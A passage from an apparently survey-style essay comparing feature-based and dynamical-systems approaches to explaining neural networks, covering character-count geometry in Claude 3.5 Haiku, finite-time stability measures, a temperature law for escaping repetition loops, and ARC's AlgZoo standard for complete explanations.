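In one detailed study, the two kinds of description worked best together. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, but it has to track how many characters are already on the line, how many will fit, and how long the next word is.

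The researchers first found ten features that respond to the number of characters on the line, each over its own range. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. Because the ranges overlap, the features looked like samples from a continuous curve.

To find the curve, they averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. The features mark places along the curve, and the relative activity of two neighboring features gives a position between them.

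The representation of the count was strongly curved, even though a linear readout could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curvature as a compromise. A separate dimension for each of 150 counts would take too many dimensions, while a single straight dimension would make neighboring counts hard to tell apart.

The curve also makes the next step easier to explain. Imagine a simplified version in which both the count c and the line width w lie on a circle, at angles θc and θw. If an attention head rotates one of them by an angle φ, the match between them is

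cos(θ(w − c) − φ)

The head responds most strongly when w − c, the number of characters remaining, equals φ/θ. Several heads with different rotations can together estimate how many characters are left. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align them in this way. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

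Interventions supported this account. Replacing the six-dimensional representation of one count with that of another changed where the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break.

Neither method would have done as well alone. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Features pointed them to the right quantities. But the features alone split one curve into many pieces and interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". The geometric description removed much of that complexity, but it took a lot of researcher time and depended on having a known quantity, such as a count, to place along the curve. Nobody knows what that quantity would be for a concept such as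 irony.

This analysis is geometric rather than fully dynamical. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the count at each token by attending to earlier tokens, so the curve isn't a set of resting states that holds the count from one token to the next. An LSTM or Mamba would have to carry the count in its recurrent state. For those models, researchers could follow the same steps and also measure whether an error in the count fades, persists or grows.

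### Where long-run concepts stop applying

Attractors and Lyapunov exponents describe a system's long-run behavior, which a language model may never reach. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* distinguishes three processes that can be treated as time in a transformer: passing through layers, training, and generating tokens. Attractors and Lyapunov exponents are difficult to apply to each process for a different reason.

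A forward pass has only as many steps as there are layers, from 6 to about 100, so the paper recommends versions of these concepts defined over a finite time. Suppose a disturbance doubles in each of the first 10 layers and then shrinks by 10 percent in each of the next 14. It ends up 234 times its original size, an average exponential growth rate of 0.23 per layer, even though it shrank in more than half of the layers. That average is correct for the 24 layers, but it can't be used to predict what would happen in a 25th. The same caution applies to *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025), which reports attractor-like motion in a transformer's lower layers. The motion may approach some region for several layers, but the layers that follow are different, so we can't see whether it would have stayed there.

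Training poses a different problem because the rule that updates the weights changes with the data and the learning rate. During generation, a transformer's state is the entire text so far, which grows with every token and so can never return to an earlier value. Researchers who call a repeated phrase an attractor are describing only the most recent part of that state.

Recurrent models have a fixed-size state, so they avoid the problem of a growing one. In looped models, researchers can keep running the same layers, which avoids the problem of limited depth.

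The paper also gives an example in which a simple dynamical law makes a useful prediction. When a model is stuck repeating a phrase, let g be the gap between the score of the repeated token and that of its best competitor. At sampling temperature T, the competitor is e^(−g/T) times as probable as the repeated token. Over N tokens, the expected number of escapes is about N e^(−g/T), which reaches 1 when

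T ≈ g / ln N

For a gap of 5, the model needs a temperature of about 1.09 to escape within 100 tokens and about 0.72 to escape within 1,000. In practice, the gap grows as the phrase repeats and then levels off. Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia confirmed this dependence of escape on temperature.

The law scales very well because it has one main variable and applies to models of different sizes. But it doesn't identify the components that make the repeated token so probable, which a circuit analysis would look for. The paper distinguishes between describing a behavior, explaining it and solving a practical problem, and places its results mostly at the first two levels. Three methods of controlling the temperature removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Changing the sampling couldn't remove the repeated phrase from the context.

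### Different standards of success

Comparing the two approaches is difficult because researchers differ in how much they require of an explanation. At the lenient end, *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (Ugail and Howard, 2026) combines two measures from neuroscience, how long fluctuations persist and how much the synchrony between units varies, into a single index of activity in GPT-2-medium. The index was higher when the model worked through reasoning prompts than when it repeated a word, sampled at a very high temperature or ran with damaged layers.

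Telling these conditions apart doesn't identify a mechanism, and the index may partly measure the text instead of the model. Ugail and Howard damaged only the top four of the 24 layers but recorded activity in lower ones. Information moves upward through a transformer, so the damage could affect the recorded layers only by changing the text that the model generated and then took as input. If the intact and damaged models were given the same text, the index for those layers would be identical.

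Lindsey and colleagues also require an explanation to name intermediate steps, and changing one of those steps has to change the model's output as expected. The best dynamical studies meet a similar standard, such as the one that removed the modifier subspace from the sentiment GRU. A successful intervention shows that part of an explanation is right, but not how much is missing. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from the prompts where the method worked, while most fixed-point studies chose tasks that were likely to give a clear picture. We therefore can't learn much about which method is better by comparing a success rate of one quarter on a production model with a clear result on a flip-flop network.

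The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. It is a collection of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, for testing whether researchers can explain a model completely. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that the team more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

The team has studied one family of recurrent networks the longest. These networks read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Each has a single layer with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. A network with 4 hidden units that reads 3 numbers has 32 weights (4 input, 16 recurrent and 12 output). One with 16 hidden units that reads 10 numbers has 432 (16 input, 256 recurrent and 160 output), and the team has not managed to explain it fully.

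The Alignment Research Center judges an explanation by whether it can estimate a property of the network, such as its accuracy, more efficiently than testing the network on random inputs. Random testing is hard to beat on the 432-parameter network. If the network's true accuracy is 95 percent, 10,000 random sequences give an estimate with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. This takes roughly 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. *AlgZoo* says the team would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match random sampling on this network.

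Standard fixed-point analysis reveals little about this network, even though it is recurrent and has only 16 units. The parameter count leaves no room for bias terms, so without input the update is h → ReLU(Wh). Multiplying the state by a positive number multiplies the result by the same number, so every positive multiple of a fixed point is also a fixed point. A nonzero fixed point requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Otherwise, the only fixed point is zero. The network also receives a new number at each of its ten steps and then stops, so its answer depends entirely on the path its state takes in response to the input.

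It may be more useful to describe the dynamics by which units ReLU sets to zero at each step. Once those are known, the network's update is exactly linear. Keane used this fact to analyze a recurrent network for the same kind of task, but says the account is incomplete. When the largest number comes before the second largest, each possible distance between them produces its own pattern of zeroed units. One unit mainly compares the current number with the largest so far. In principle, 16 units over 10 steps allow 2¹⁶⁰ patterns, so the approach works only if the network uses few of them, or if researchers can find groups of patterns that share an explanation.

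The dynamical account of the sentiment LSTM would also fail the AlgZoo standard. The linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original, so it couldn't be used to estimate the original's accuracy. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku are even further from providing such an estimate. But the standard can be too strict for some purposes. An explanation that estimates average accuracy less efficiently than sampling could still predict the effect of an edit, or reveal a failure so rare that 10,000 random inputs would probably miss it.

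Koren and colleagues come closest to this kind of quantitative prediction for a recurrent language-model architecture. Their formula gives the probability of correct recall from the width, state size, vocabulary size and number of facts, without running the model. However, it assumes that the model has learned the circuit, and it doesn't use the weights of a particular network. It would give the same estimate for two models of equal size even if one had trained badly, whereas the Alignment Research Center wants an explanation that would distinguish them.
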